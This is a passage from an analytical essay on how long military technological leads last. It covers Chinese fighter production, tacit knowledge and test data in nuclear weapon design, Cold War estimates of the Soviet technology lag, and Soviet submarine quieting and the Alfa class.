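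The Soviet record raises the same difficulty. The Soviet Union fielded multiple-warhead missiles less than six years after the United States did. This was in the 1970s, when, according to Gilli and Gilli, the Soviet method of catching up had stopped working. Complexity clearly slows imitation, but complexity alone does not predict how long the delay will be.

### Chinese production since 2019

By RUSI's estimate, annual J-20 production rose about sixfold between 2020 and late 2025, and the aircraft has received Chinese engines. Chinese factories can now supply engines for a large and growing fleet, which counts against the more pessimistic forecasts about Chinese industry. Gilli and Gilli quoted experts who saw poor prospects of narrowing the gap in engines in the near term, and they wrote that China would not easily erode American superiority "any time soon". ISIC Japan's *China’s Development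 of Advanced Fighter Technology* (2021) reports that Chinese institutes had also used lasers to build up a titanium disc and its blades as one piece, which saves weight in an engine. Laboratory success is still far from reliable factory production, though, and production figures don't measure how many hours an engine lasts between overhauls.

Gilli and Gilli's narrower claim has held up better. They argued that China could not catch up in a fraction of the time or at a fraction of the cost, not that it was bound to fail. The J-20 took about two decades and huge sums of money, and there is still no public evidence that it is as stealthy as the F-22 from every direction.

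But if experience is what matters, China is now gaining it quickly. A traditional rule of thumb in aircraft manufacturing is that the labour needed per aircraft falls by about 20 percent each time total output doubles. Going from 50 aircraft to 400 is three doublings, which would cut the labour per aircraft roughly in half. The rule doesn't measure stealth, but workers who fit thousands of panels also have more chances to learn which small errors increase the radar echo. Higher output should therefore help China overcome the inexperience that slowed it before 2019.

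## Designers' judgment and nuclear test data

The engineers who had to relearn how to make Fogbank lacked a manufacturing process. Warhead designers also depend on judgment, a sense, gained through experience, of which calculations to trust and which flaws matter. A country loses this judgment as its designers retire, and can rebuild it only by training successors. Designers also need the record of past nuclear explosions. This record is written down, so it outlasts the people who made it, and a spy could copy it. But nobody can produce a similar record without exploding nuclear weapons.

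None of the five major nuclear powers has openly tested a weapon since 1996. Their younger designers have never seen one of their own designs explode. The United States has conducted more than a thousand tests, and China has conducted 45.

### Could the bomb be forgotten?

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could be partly "uninvented". Their article, which MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and former members of nuclear weapons laboratories, mostly Los Alamos and Livermore. The interviews covered only unclassified matters and dealt with how designers work rather than particular weapons.

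By the spring of 1943, physicists on the wartime bomb project understood the nuclear side well enough to predict roughly how powerful a bomb would be, and several expected the rest to be easy. Robert Oppenheimer had guessed in 1942 that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years after the first plans for the Los Alamos laboratory, its technical staff numbered about 3,000. Much of the unexpected work was in explosives, electronics and metallurgy, where the physicists' existing knowledge was little help.

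By the 1980s the laboratories had simulation programs, which designers call codes, of up to a million lines. Yet one designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the codes left out major pieces of physics, and another thought they explained 95 percent of the phenomena at best and sometimes only half. Designers considered a prediction pretty good if the measured yield came within 25 percent of it. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook of weapon design and found that he could not get the knowledge onto paper.

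New designers learned by working beside older ones. Interviewees said that designers took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained, and that the United States had about 50 good ones in the late 1980s, down from a peak of 80. When a factory found a nick or scratch on a part, it often could not test whether the damage mattered, so it asked the designers to judge. Livermore's designers dealt with 150 to 200 such questions a month for each type of weapon.

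The last piece of evidence is that building a bomb remained hard even after people knew it was possible. All the later programmes seem to have taken longer than the Manhattan Project. Britain still needed five years, even though it had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos and who wrote a manual from memory. In 1944, British officials planned for an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people. By 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

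Livermore is the most striking case. Its designers could read everything Los Alamos had written, yet their first two tests, in 1953, were fizzles, explosions far weaker than intended. The first was so weak that the tower holding the device stayed up.

MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude from this that documents alone are not enough to build a nuclear weapon. If everyone stopped designing and making the weapons for about two generations, the missing skills could die out, and even a country with a complete archive would have to reinvent part of the technology. They do not claim that losing these skills would make a bomb impossible.

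The length of the foreign programmes is weak evidence of how hard design is, because those countries also had to produce their own plutonium or enriched uranium, usually with fewer resources than the Manhattan Project. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that they cannot separate the difficulty of design from the difficulty of producing the material. Livermore had access to American nuclear material, but it deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos, so its failures are better evidence that new designs are difficult than that instructions are hard to follow.

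The designers also had a motive to stress the importance of their own judgment. Many opposed a ban on testing, and one of their best arguments was that computer codes were inadequate. But laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny that judgment mattered, and neither did the computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend the codes.

### The objection from first tests

The Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India all succeeded with their first nuclear test, which suggests that judgment built up through testing is not indispensable. North Korea is the exception among countries that have openly tested. Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Testing Chronology* describes the country's 2006 explosion as an assumed fizzle.

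An American experiment in the 1960s supports the same conclusion. *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, published in Nautilus, describes how Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design a credible one from unclassified sources. They produced a plausible design but did not have to build it, and MacKenzie and Spinardi's cases suggest that most of the difficulty was in the building.

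First tests succeeded partly because the designers had already run so many non-nuclear trials. Los Alamos used more than 20,000 explosive castings in 18 months of such trials. Early bombs were also big and had generous margins, and even designers who insisted on the importance of judgment agreed that the physics of such weapons was forgiving. Modern American warheads are much less forgiving. Competition between the laboratories and military demand for light weapons pushed designs close to what designers called "the cliff", where a small change in conditions can ruin the explosion.

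Designers' judgment therefore explains the American monopoly poorly, since any well-organised state could end it with a heavy, simple bomb. It better explains the American lead in light warheads after 1962, though probably less than the interviews suggest. The designers were more confident in their calculations for the fusion stage of a hydrogen bomb than for the fission stage that sets it off, and three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs took less time to do so than it had.

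Dennis similarly argues that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" that does not stop a determined programme from acquiring weapons. He adds that tacit knowledge can be built into equipment. Copying DNA once required a technician with unusual manual skill, and now requires a machine that anyone can buy. MacKenzie and Spinardi doubted that equipment had replaced much of the tacit knowledge needed to build nuclear bombs. Iraq bought foreign machine tools, computer programs and instruments, and by 1991 it had at least five designs but no practical weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi blame a shortage of skilled people, though Israel had also bombed the Iraqi reactor in 1981.

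Later writers have used the idea of uninvention for different purposes. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats fading skill as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, along with its materials and institutions. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes the American arms control specialist Christopher Ford, who warns that weapon design can be "terribly hard to re-learn" after a long absence. If he is right, a state that disarmed could not count on rearming quickly in a crisis. A country that keeps its weapons but stops developing new ones also loses design skill as its designers age, and an American designer who was 30 at the last US test, in 1992, is now 64.

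### A thousand tests against 45

The test counts below come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, and the dates of the most recent tests come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Nuclear Testing 101 Fact Sheet* (2022).

| Country | First test | Most recent test | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | 23 September 1992 | 1,030 |
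| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 24 October 1990 | 715 |
| Britain | October 1952 | 26 November 1991 | 45 |
| France | February 1960 | 27 January 1996 | 210 |
| China | October 1964 | 29 July 1996 | 45 |
| India | May 1974 | 13 May 1998 | 3 |
| Pakistan | 28 May 1998 | 30 May 1998 | 2 |
| North Korea | October 2006 | 3 September 2017 | 6 |

Counts of American tests differ slightly. Some include the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, for a total of 1,032. The US Energy Department now counts 1,054 because it includes 24 joint tests with Britain. The tally also counts several weapons exploded at once as one test, and NTI's *Global Nuclear Testing 1945-2006* notes that the totals include 27 American and 116 Soviet "peaceful" explosions. None of this changes the comparison with China much. The United States averaged about 22 tests a year over 47 years, so China's total equals roughly two years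 of American testing.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain observed a testing moratorium from November 1958 to September 1961, and in 1963 they signed a treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Most later tests took place underground, where engineers could run cables from the device to recorders on the surface. The Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* lists 815 underground tests for the United States and 22 for China, a higher ratio than in their overall totals.

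The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, would forbid nuclear explosions everywhere. It is still not in force because 44 named states must ratify it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In practice, national moratoria keep the major powers from testing, and each government can end its own moratorium when it chooses.

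### How old explosions check new calculations

A code divides a simulated weapon into many small cells, calculates how each one changes over a tiny step of time, and then repeats the process. Some of the numbers it needs come from well-established physics, but others represent processes too complicated to calculate or too extreme to measure in a laboratory. To set those numbers, designers run the code on a weapon that was exploded in an earlier test, compare the result with what the instruments recorded, and adjust the numbers until the two agree. Designers at the American laboratories would not use a new code until it reproduced the results of earlier tests.

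One test is rarely enough to show how much each process contributed to the yield, because it mostly measures their combined effect. Suppose that two poorly understood processes, A and B, both contribute, and that a test gives 100 kilotons. Each process could have contributed 50 kilotons, or A could have contributed 20 and B 80. The designers then test a different device, in which A should contribute twice as much. The yield should be 150 kilotons if the contributions to the first test were equal, but only 120 if they were 20 and 80. A computer code with the wrong split could therefore match the first test perfectly and fail to predict the second.

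A varied test record is therefore more useful than many repetitions of one test. MacKenzie and Spinardi's sources estimated that 10 to 30 percent of American tests were meant to study the physics rather than try out a particular weapon. Even 10 percent is about 100 tests, more than twice as many as China has carried out for all purposes.

The United States ran 23 times as many nuclear tests as China, but its advantage is smaller than that ratio. If every test measured the same quantity equally well, the error in the average would shrink with the square root of the number of tests, so the United States would know that quantity only about 4.8 times as precisely as China. The United States benefited more from the variety of weapons and conditions its tests covered.

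Since 1992 the United States has added to this record with experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, the programme behind them, stockpile stewardship, began at a meeting that was going badly for the directors of the weapons laboratories. One director offered to keep the arsenal reliable without tests if the laboratories received as much money as they had for testing. The programme cost $4.5 billion a year at first and later more than $8 billion.

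Its main facilities each reproduce part of what happens in a weapon. At Los Alamos, powerful X-ray machines photograph mock warheads as explosives compress a substitute for the nuclear material. The Z machine uses huge pulses of electricity to squeeze materials so physicists can measure how they behave under extreme pressure. The National Ignition Facility at Livermore fires lasers at a tiny capsule of fusion fuel, and in December 2022 the fuel released more energy than the lasers had delivered.

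That shot released about 3 megajoules, about the same as three-quarters of a kilogram of TNT. A W76 warhead releases more than a hundred million times as much. Laser fusion can therefore test how well a code models burning fuel on a very small scale, but it cannot show how all the parts of a warhead behave together. Only the old nuclear tests show that, so a country with a long record of them can also learn more from its lasers and X-ray machines.

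### How far the data are "unreplicable"

China could physically gather the same evidence as the United States, but only by breaking its testing moratorium, which is usually what people mean when they call the American data unreplicable. China would need about 45 years to match the American number of tests at the average American pace, but it has no reason to try, since a few well-chosen tests could answer its most important questions.

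China might also obtain the data without testing. Dennis points out that a 1999 case against a Los Alamos scientist was so serious because of the feared loss of simulation codes. The adjusted numbers in a stolen code would contain much of what American designers had learned from their tests, but the thief would still need judgment to know where those numbers could be trusted.

Faster computers only partly narrow the gap. They slowly reduce the errors that arise because the cells in a simulation are too large. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions requires eight times as many cells and twice as many time steps, and so 16 times as much computation. A computer a thousand times faster therefore allows cells only about 5.6 times narrower. Other errors arise because the code leaves out a process or describes it wrongly, and faster computers don't fix these. China had the world's fastest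 supercomputer for much of the 2010s, so a shortage of computing power probably isn't what limits its designers.

The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 showed how calculations can go wrong without tests to check them. Older designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people came to believe the computer codes completely, especially as senior staff left. When testing resumed, a test showed that the codes had badly underestimated how ageing affected certain weapons, which cast doubt on many weapons in the arsenal. Designers say that they now understand that particular problem. They also say that the weapons of that period were more forgiving than today's.

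Test data are most useful for weapons close to those already tested. A designer who slightly changes a proven warhead can interpolate between known results, but must extrapolate beyond them for an unfamiliar arrangement. The long American test record covers a wider range of designs, so American designers can make more kinds of changes with reasonable confidence. The advantage could be small for a truly new type of weapon.

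The warheads in the existing arsenal also gradually become less like the ones that were tested. Materials decay, suppliers close and replacement parts differ slightly from the originals, so someone has to decide whether a warhead is still close enough to the one that exploded in Nevada decades ago. When 22 leading current and retired members of Los Alamos met in 1993, several worried about who would make such decisions. One said that plenty of people would be willing to certify untested weapons, especially their own, and suggested that if the laboratories could not test, the United States should consider giving up its ability to design and certify nuclear weapons altogether.

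China has greatly expanded its arsenal despite having less test data, presumably using designs it had proved by 1996. The moratorium may make it harder for China to develop a lighter warhead or improve its existing designs, and the CIA official quoted in 2002 expected it to need more tests for such work. The United States is under the same restriction, but its proven designs were more advanced when testing stopped.

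### The testing dispute of 2025 and 2026

At the end of October 2025, President Trump announced that he had told the Defense Department to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Energy Department is responsible for testing warheads and already does so routinely without nuclear explosions. Some people thought the order meant explosive tests and others thought it meant missile tests, and statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not settle the matter. A few days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the planned tests would not include nuclear explosions.

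The experts Losey (2025) interviewed for the Defense News article *Experts* agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could use the opportunity to catch up. The square-root rule gives a rough idea of why. If the United States and China each carried out ten more tests, China's total would rise from 45 to 55 and its error would fall by about 10 percent. The American total would rise from 1,030 to 1,040, and its error would fall by half a percent.

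That calculation leaves out some possible American gains. A single test of an old warhead might reveal an unexpected effect of ageing, as happened after the 1958–61 moratorium, and a test programme would train a new generation of designers. But the United States already has expensive experiments for studying old warheads, and China would also train new designers and gain test data, which it has much less of. On balance the experts' view seems right, as long as China is not already testing.

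American officials say that it is. In February 2026 the State Department publicly accused China of carrying out a nuclear explosive test in June 2020, which China denied. The organisation that runs the test ban treaty's monitoring network said it had detected no event at the time consistent with a nuclear test explosion. The Americans allege that China used decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. A small explosion hidden this way can be hard to tell from a minor earthquake or a mine blast, so the network's statement does not rule out the allegation, and the public has to rely largely on what American officials say.

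If the allegation is true, China may be gaining test data during its moratorium that the United States is not. A very small explosion could help its designers check how the chain reaction begins, but it would not show how a complete warhead performs at full yield. Secret tests would therefore narrow the gap in data much more slowly than open ones. If the United States resumed full testing, China would be free to do the same.

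The most visible American response so far has been to improve detection. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to help it recognise low-yield nuclear explosions (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment directly to the allegations against China.

A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns about a new arms race* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to visits to each other's nuclear sites. If the visits included test sites, American specialists might be able to look for new tunnels and place sensors close enough to detect a muffled explosion. In return, China would learn about American activity in Nevada, and neither side would have to hand over data from its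 past tests.

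## Technological lag: what Cold War intelligence estimated

During the Cold War, American officials regularly estimated how far behind the Soviet Union was. "Five years behind" could describe several gaps, and estimators did not always say which one they meant.

A lag in basic technology is the time between one country having a technique ready to build into weapons and its rival reaching the same point. A lag in fielded systems is the time between the two countries putting comparable weapons into service. A difference in performance is how much better one side's equipment is on a given date, such as how much farther its radar can detect a target, and is measured in units like kilometres or decibels instead of years.

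These gaps can differ greatly for the same weapon. By Haas's dates, the Soviet Union was several years further behind in submarine quietness than in mounting machinery on rafts. Basic research can also be far ahead of anything in service. The US Air Force began developing electronic flight controls around 1960 and took more than twenty years to field them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Preview of the Technology Revolution*.

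In 1983 the American intelligence agencies put the Soviet lag in basic military technology at about five years. The figure comes from a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment in which agencies can record dissent. The CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* (1984) reproduces the estimate's summary. The analysts counted a technology as available once it was ready for a weapons programme, and expected deployment to take at least another five to 12 years.

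They also found that the Soviet Union moved computer technology into deployed weapons an average of six years faster than the United States, because it modernised its weapons so often. For example, if the United States had a new computer ready in 1975 and took ten years to field it, the computer would enter service in 1985. If the Soviet Union had an equivalent five years later, in 1980, and took four years to field it, the Soviet version would enter service in 1984, a year before the American one. If the Soviet computer had instead been 15 years behind, it would have entered service nine years after the American one, even on the faster schedule.

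A technological lag reduces performance more when the technology is improving quickly. If jet engines gain 2 percent in thrust each year, a country five years behind has engines with about 9 percent less thrust. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled roughly every two years, so a country five years behind had chips with less than a fifth as many.

### The official estimates

Every year the Pentagon rated the United States and the Soviet Union in 20 basic technologies. In 1986 it put the United States ahead in 14 and the two countries level in six, The Christian Science Monitor's *East-West 'battle of the drawing boards'* reported. The CIA's *Two Variants of Unclassified Comparison of Soviet Union and the US* (1986) includes a version with the United States ahead in 15, the two countries level in three, and the Soviet Union ahead in conventional and nuclear warheads. Each rating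 was an average over a whole field, so the Soviet lead in nuclear warheads may reflect its lead in very large weapons, even though the United States led in light ones.

The Pentagon rated deployed systems separately. One such chart, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Comparison of Deployed Technology*, showed the United States ahead in most types of weapon but the Soviet Union gaining in several. In *The Soviet Attack Submarine Force* (1971), the CIA judged the new Victor class noisier than American nuclear submarines and too noisy to follow another submarine secretly.

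The table also includes the Office of the Secretary of Defense's 1985 report *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*.

| Source and date | Subject | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1971 | Victor-class submarines | Noisier than American boats | CIA analysts' judgment, without a lag in years |
| CIA, 1983 estimate | All military technology | About 5 years behind | Analysts' average over many fields, some measured and some inferred |
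| CIA, 1983 estimate | Microelectronics | 3–5 years behind, down from 10–12 in the mid-1970s | Analysts' judgment after consulting American specialists |
| CIA, 1983 estimate | Computing | 5–15 years behind | Analysts' judgment after consulting American specialists |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985 | Microelectronics | 4–6 years behind, down from 10–12 | No method given for the figure, but a count of Western equipment acquired |
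| The Christian Science Monitor, 1986 | 20 basic technologies | US ahead in 14, level in 6 | Pentagon ratings, drawing on intelligence |
| Air & Space Forces Magazine, undated | Deployed systems | US ahead in most types | Pentagon's average rating for each type of weapon |

The Soviet position varied widely by field. According to the 1983 estimate, the Soviet Union led the world in chemical weapons and parts of laser research, while the 1985 report found it level or slightly ahead in materials, explosives and sensors for tanks, artillery and similar weapons. Computing and signal processing, which it needed to find submarines and stealth aircraft, were among the fields where it lagged furthest.

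The analysts warned that a lag in technology does not make a weapon inadequate for its purpose. They also thought the Soviets had become better at developing advanced weapons than at producing them. Production problems were already disrupting the T-72 tank, MiG-31 fighter and Typhoon missile submarine programs.

The largest change was in microelectronics. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, a lag of 10 to 12 years means American chips had 32 to 64 times as many transistors as Soviet ones, while a lag of three to five years means they had about three to six times as many.

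American officials attributed much of this progress to Western equipment. Soviet buyers acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of chip-making equipment between the early 1970s and early 1980s. Soviet engineers also copied Intel's 8080A microprocessor and gave their version a closely matching part number.

The 1985 report used Soviet data on the value of the acquisitions. Soviet officials estimated, for instance, that documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter had saved them five years in developing their own. Officials who obtain foreign documents have a reason to exaggerate their value, and the Pentagon acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings. It still thought these figures were conservative, because they probably left out capital costs.

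Copying also tends to keep a country behind, because it can't start copying a chip until another country has made it. The Pentagon expected the gap in microelectronics to widen again, because engineers copying newer chips would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and master more complex manufacturing. Two years earlier the intelligence agencies had expected the overall gap in military technology to keep narrowing. The Soviet Union collapsed before either forecast could be fully tested.

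### Forecasts and outcomes

Other forecasts can be checked, but an overall accuracy score would mean little because so many were easy. The CIA's *Accuracy of Intel Estimates* compares such a score to the batting average of a major-league baseball team playing amateurs. The cases below were harder and include some well-known failures, so they are not a fair sample. The figures for the stockpile, bombers and missiles come from the historian Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

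| Subject | American estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First Soviet atomic test | Most probably mid-1953 | August 1949 |
| Soviet atomic bombs in 1950 | 25 | No stockpile of ready weapons |
| Soviet heavy bombers, projected in 1955–57 | 700–800 | Never more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers |
| Soviet intercontinental missiles in mid-1961, projected in December 1957 | Up to 500 | 4 |
| Soviet intercontinental missiles in mid-1964, projected in June 1961 | Up to 400 | About 209 |
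| Delta-class submarines of 1976 | Quiet | Not quiet |
| Victor III submarines | Louder than they proved to be | Quieter than expected |

Intelligence analysts first underestimated Soviet progress toward an atomic bomb, then overestimated the Soviet arsenal. Before the first Soviet test in August 1949, they thought the Soviet Union was several years from a bomb. A year after the test, they estimated that it had 25 bombs that could be used against the United States, when it had no stockpile of ready weapons.

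Forecasts for long-range missiles followed a similar course. Between 1954 and early 1957, estimators expected the first Soviet intercontinental missiles to be operational in 1960 or 1961, which was close to what happened. Then the Soviet Union tested one in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. Estimators changed the date to 1958 or 1959 and predicted hundreds of missiles soon afterwards. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had deployed only a handful of the bulky first model. Its leaders were waiting for a better one.

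The estimators then overcorrected and, according to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, underestimated the Soviet missile build-up of the next few years.

For submarines, the US Navy first overestimated Soviet progress in quieting, then underestimated it. Its technical community predicted that the Delta submarines of 1976 would be quiet, but they were not. The Victor III, which entered service two or three years later, was quieter than the navy had estimated. With an error of even 6 decibels, American crews would have heard it at about half the distance they expected.

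Each of these errors followed a surprise or an error in the opposite direction. Analysts may have overcorrected, though with so few cases, the pattern could be coincidence.

A mistaken estimate of performance can also undermine a claim about lag. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) reprints a report in which the CIA called improved missile accuracy the most striking benefit the Soviet Union had gained from Western guidance technology. Soviet factories had bought American grinding machines that could make small precision bearings in large numbers. The CIA thought they could probably have made good enough bearings on their own machines, but that it would have taken longer and they would have had to reject an abnormally high number. But as Podvig found, American analysts had greatly exaggerated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, so the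 CIA's best example of a closing gap rested partly on an overestimate.

### Where the errors came from

Analysts who lacked evidence about Soviet plans often assumed that Soviet leaders wanted what Americans would want in their place. Garthoff traces the inflated bomber forecasts partly to misjudging how many bombers the Soviet military thought it needed. The same assumption may explain the error about the Delta class. American designers considered quietness essential in a missile submarine, but the Delta could fire its missiles from protected waters near home. Ira Dyer, an acoustics expert at MIT, said in 1987 that for a long time the Soviets "didn't seem to give a damn" about submarine noise (quoted in *Russia's Victor III*, The National Interest, 2020).

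Assumptions like these can survive contrary evidence. In 1958 Abbott Smith, a senior CIA estimator, reviewed seven years of estimates on the Soviet Union and found that the worst mistakes were political. He complained that analysts had built a picture of the country and "whatever happened had to be made to fit into that picture". Analysts showed the same habit in a technical estimate when they neglected signs that the Soviet Union had plenty of uranium.

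The armed services also had an interest in what the estimates concluded. Between 1955 and 1961 they contributed most of the material for military estimates, according to the CIA's *Soviet Navy Intelligence and Analysis During the Cold War*. The US Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, consistently gave the highest figures for Soviet bombers and missiles. In June 1961 it expected the Soviet Union to have up to 1,150 intercontinental missiles by mid-1965, more than five times the actual number. The army and navy competed with the air force for money, so they had an interest in a smaller missile threat. Their estimates were much lower and also closer to the truth, so a motive for bias does not prove that an estimate is wrong.

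American intelligence agencies sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence. When the Soviet Union stopped testing long-range missiles for much of 1958 and 1959, the US air force concluded that the missile worked and was being deployed. The CIA, the army and the navy correctly suspected technical problems.

Such disagreements continued into the 1980s. In the Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict, 1982-92* (1983), the army's intelligence chief objected that the estimate substantially understated Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that the Soviet Union could deploy defences that would significantly affect the nuclear balance in that decade. The Christian Science Monitor reported critics' complaints that Pentagon officials were most likely to see an alarming technology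 gap when their budgets were under threat.

Many analysts overestimated the Soviet threat because they thought it safer. Garthoff describes a belief that underestimating the threat could bring defeat, while overestimating it would only lead to more defense spending than necessary. That reasoning may suit someone deciding how many weapons to buy, but it makes the estimates a biased measure of how far ahead the United States was.

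Finally, some aspects of a weapon's performance are very hard to judge before it is in use. A satellite can photograph bombers on an airfield, and a listening station can pick up the radio signals from a missile test, but a photograph of a submarine in a shipyard reveals little about how loud it will be at sea. In 1971 CIA analysts saw that the torpedo-tube shutters on new Soviet submarines were three feet across instead of two, and suspected a new weapon. They had no comparable outward sign of how well the machinery inside was mounted to limit noise.

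Analysts could also misjudge equipment that had been in service for years. From 1958 the CIA flew aircraft through the Berlin air corridors to measure the power of Soviet radars. The flights showed that Soviet radars covered low altitudes far better than American analysts had estimated, and the Strategic Air Command changed its bombers' planned wartime routes.

Even accurate measurements of a deployed weapon show technology that is years old. According to the 1983 estimate, Soviet planners froze most of a weapon's critical technology when they decided to develop it, and a major new system then took nine to 12 years to reach service. A weapon that entered service in 1983 therefore reflected Soviet technology from between 1971 and 1974. An analyst who compared it with American laboratory technology in 1983 would have overstated the Soviet lag in basic technology by about a decade.

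## Unable or unwilling: whether rivals failed to copy or chose not to

American analysts often assumed that Soviet leaders wanted what Americans would have wanted in their place. The same assumption can distort an explanation of why a lead lasted. If a rival's submarines are still loud twenty years after another navy's became quiet, the rival may have tried to make them quieter and failed, or it may have cared little about noise and worked on making them faster. An analyst can't tell which happened just by measuring how loud the submarines are.

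In a mixed case, the rival could copy the weapon but thinks it costs too much. If quieting adds a quarter to the price of a submarine, a navy that can afford 100 loud boats could instead buy 80 quiet ones. An admiral who hopes to overwhelm enemy convoys with numbers may sensibly choose the 100, but might choose differently once the enemy gets better at listening for them.

Heavy spending with poor results suggests that a rival was unable to copy a technology, and very little spending suggests that it wasn't trying. Cancelled projects are harder to interpret, because governments cancel designs that fail and also designs that work but cost too much. Records of decisions can settle the question, although officials who failed to build something may later claim they never wanted it. The most useful evidence is how fast the rival improves once it makes the technology a priority. If it lacked only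 the desire, it should catch up within one or two generations of equipment.

### Submarines

Robert Morse, the US Navy's research chief, told Congress in 1965 that there was "no real magic" in quieting submarines, and he expected the Soviets to follow one day. But he added in the same testimony, which Cote quotes, that putting the technology into practice was not necessarily easy and took many small steps.

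Morse's answer gives some support to both explanations. A determined rival could copy work that involves no secrets or magic, but if the work takes many steps, a late starter will stay behind for years however determined it is. Morse also thought the Americans had progressed so far because they could measure their submarines' noise accurately and knew how easily it gave a submarine away. A navy with poorer listening equipment would have less reason to worry about its own noise.

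The Americans considered cost too. In 1964 Rear Admiral E.B. Hooper, who directed the navy's research on hunting submarines, told Congress that the Soviet Union could improve its submarines but would have to take the resources from something else.

Soviet leaders invested in submarines even while cutting other forces. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev cut the armed forces by millions of men and left at least four cruisers unfinished, according to the CIA's history of its work on the Soviet navy. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, who commanded the navy, later complained that influential people had thought atomic weapons made it worthless. Yet Khrushchev moved money into new submarines, and by 1971 the Soviet Union had about 335, the largest submarine fleet in the world.

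In 1971 the CIA described three phases in what the Soviet navy wanted from these submarines. Until 1957 the aim was to cut the supply route from America to Europe. Stalin may have planned as many as 1,000 new submarines for this purpose, and Soviet yards built 292. From about 1958 the main target was the American aircraft carrier, and the navy bought submarines armed with cruise missiles. From about 1967 it wanted submarines that could hunt American missile submarines.

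By the third phase the Soviet navy wanted quieter submarines than it was getting, so indifference to noise is a plausible explanation only for the first two. A submarine has to be quiet to follow another unnoticed, and the CIA noted that Soviet naval statements of the time called for submarines that were quieter as well as faster and deeper-diving. The Victor class, the best Soviet submarine hunter in 1971, could reach about 32 knots but was too loud to trail another submarine undetected.

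### The Alfa class

Soviet designers put some of their greatest efforts into speed and depth. The Alfa-class attack submarine, which American analysts first noticed in Leningrad in 1969, had a titanium hull. Titanium is stronger than steel and a third lighter, but three to five times as expensive. Air ruins a titanium weld, so the welder has to surround the joint with a gas such as argon. The Alfa's reactor used liquid metal as a coolant, which let it produce a lot of power for its size, and automation kept the crew small.

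*Unravelling a Cold War Mystery* (Thamm, 1993), written by the naval intelligence officer responsible for the case, describes how hard it was to persuade the US Navy that the Alfa, a Soviet submarine with a titanium hull, existed. The CIA twice brought in outside experts, and most of them doubted that a shipyard could shape and weld thick titanium plates for a whole class of submarines, although Soviet yards were already doing it. The first Alfa took seven or eight years to build instead of the usual one or two, and liquid metal spilled out of its reactor during sea trials. The Soviet navy continued the programme anyway and had at least six Alfas in service by 1985.

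In 1979 American sensors recorded an Alfa exceeding 40 knots underwater. Cote gives its top speed as 45 knots and its operating depth as 2,000 to 2,500 feet (about 600 to 760 metres). Its speed was a form of protection, because a torpedo needs to be 50 percent faster than its target and would have to reach about 67 knots to catch an Alfa at full speed. Even the improved American Mark 48 of the late 1980s reportedly reached only 63. Speed and depth were a reasonable alternative to quietness as long as the other side didn't respond with better torpedoes, but the United States did.

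The Alfa was also noisy. The newsletter Trench Art says its internal machinery made it easy to detect. It quotes Doug Littlejohns, a retired British submarine commander, who called the Alfa a huge step forward in design but asked "what is the point?" Cote considers the class a failure, whether for technical or financial reasons, and thinks it helped the US Navy more than the Soviet one because it provoked investment in torpedoes.

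The Alfa is hard to dismiss as evidence about Soviet priorities, because a government that accepted what Thamm calls an "almost prohibitive cost" for speed and depth could have found money for quieting. The expert panels also show the risk of inferring from a rival's record that it cannot do something.

But the Alfa does not prove that Soviet industry could have built quiet submarines at the same time, because a country can be good at welding titanium and bad at quieting. Welding titanium is one very hard problem, and two shipyards could concentrate on it for years. Quieting a submarine means fixing many small faults in parts from many suppliers.

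### Who had to be willing

The Soviet Union's willingness to build quiet submarines did not depend on the navy alone, because separate and powerful ministries controlled the shipyards. When USS Gurnard turned out noisy, the US Navy imposed tough and costly quality control on the yard and its suppliers. The Soviet navy found it harder to win such arguments, according to Cote, because it had to persuade another ministry to bear the cost. Soviet admirals may therefore have wanted quieter submarines for years before the yards were willing to build them.

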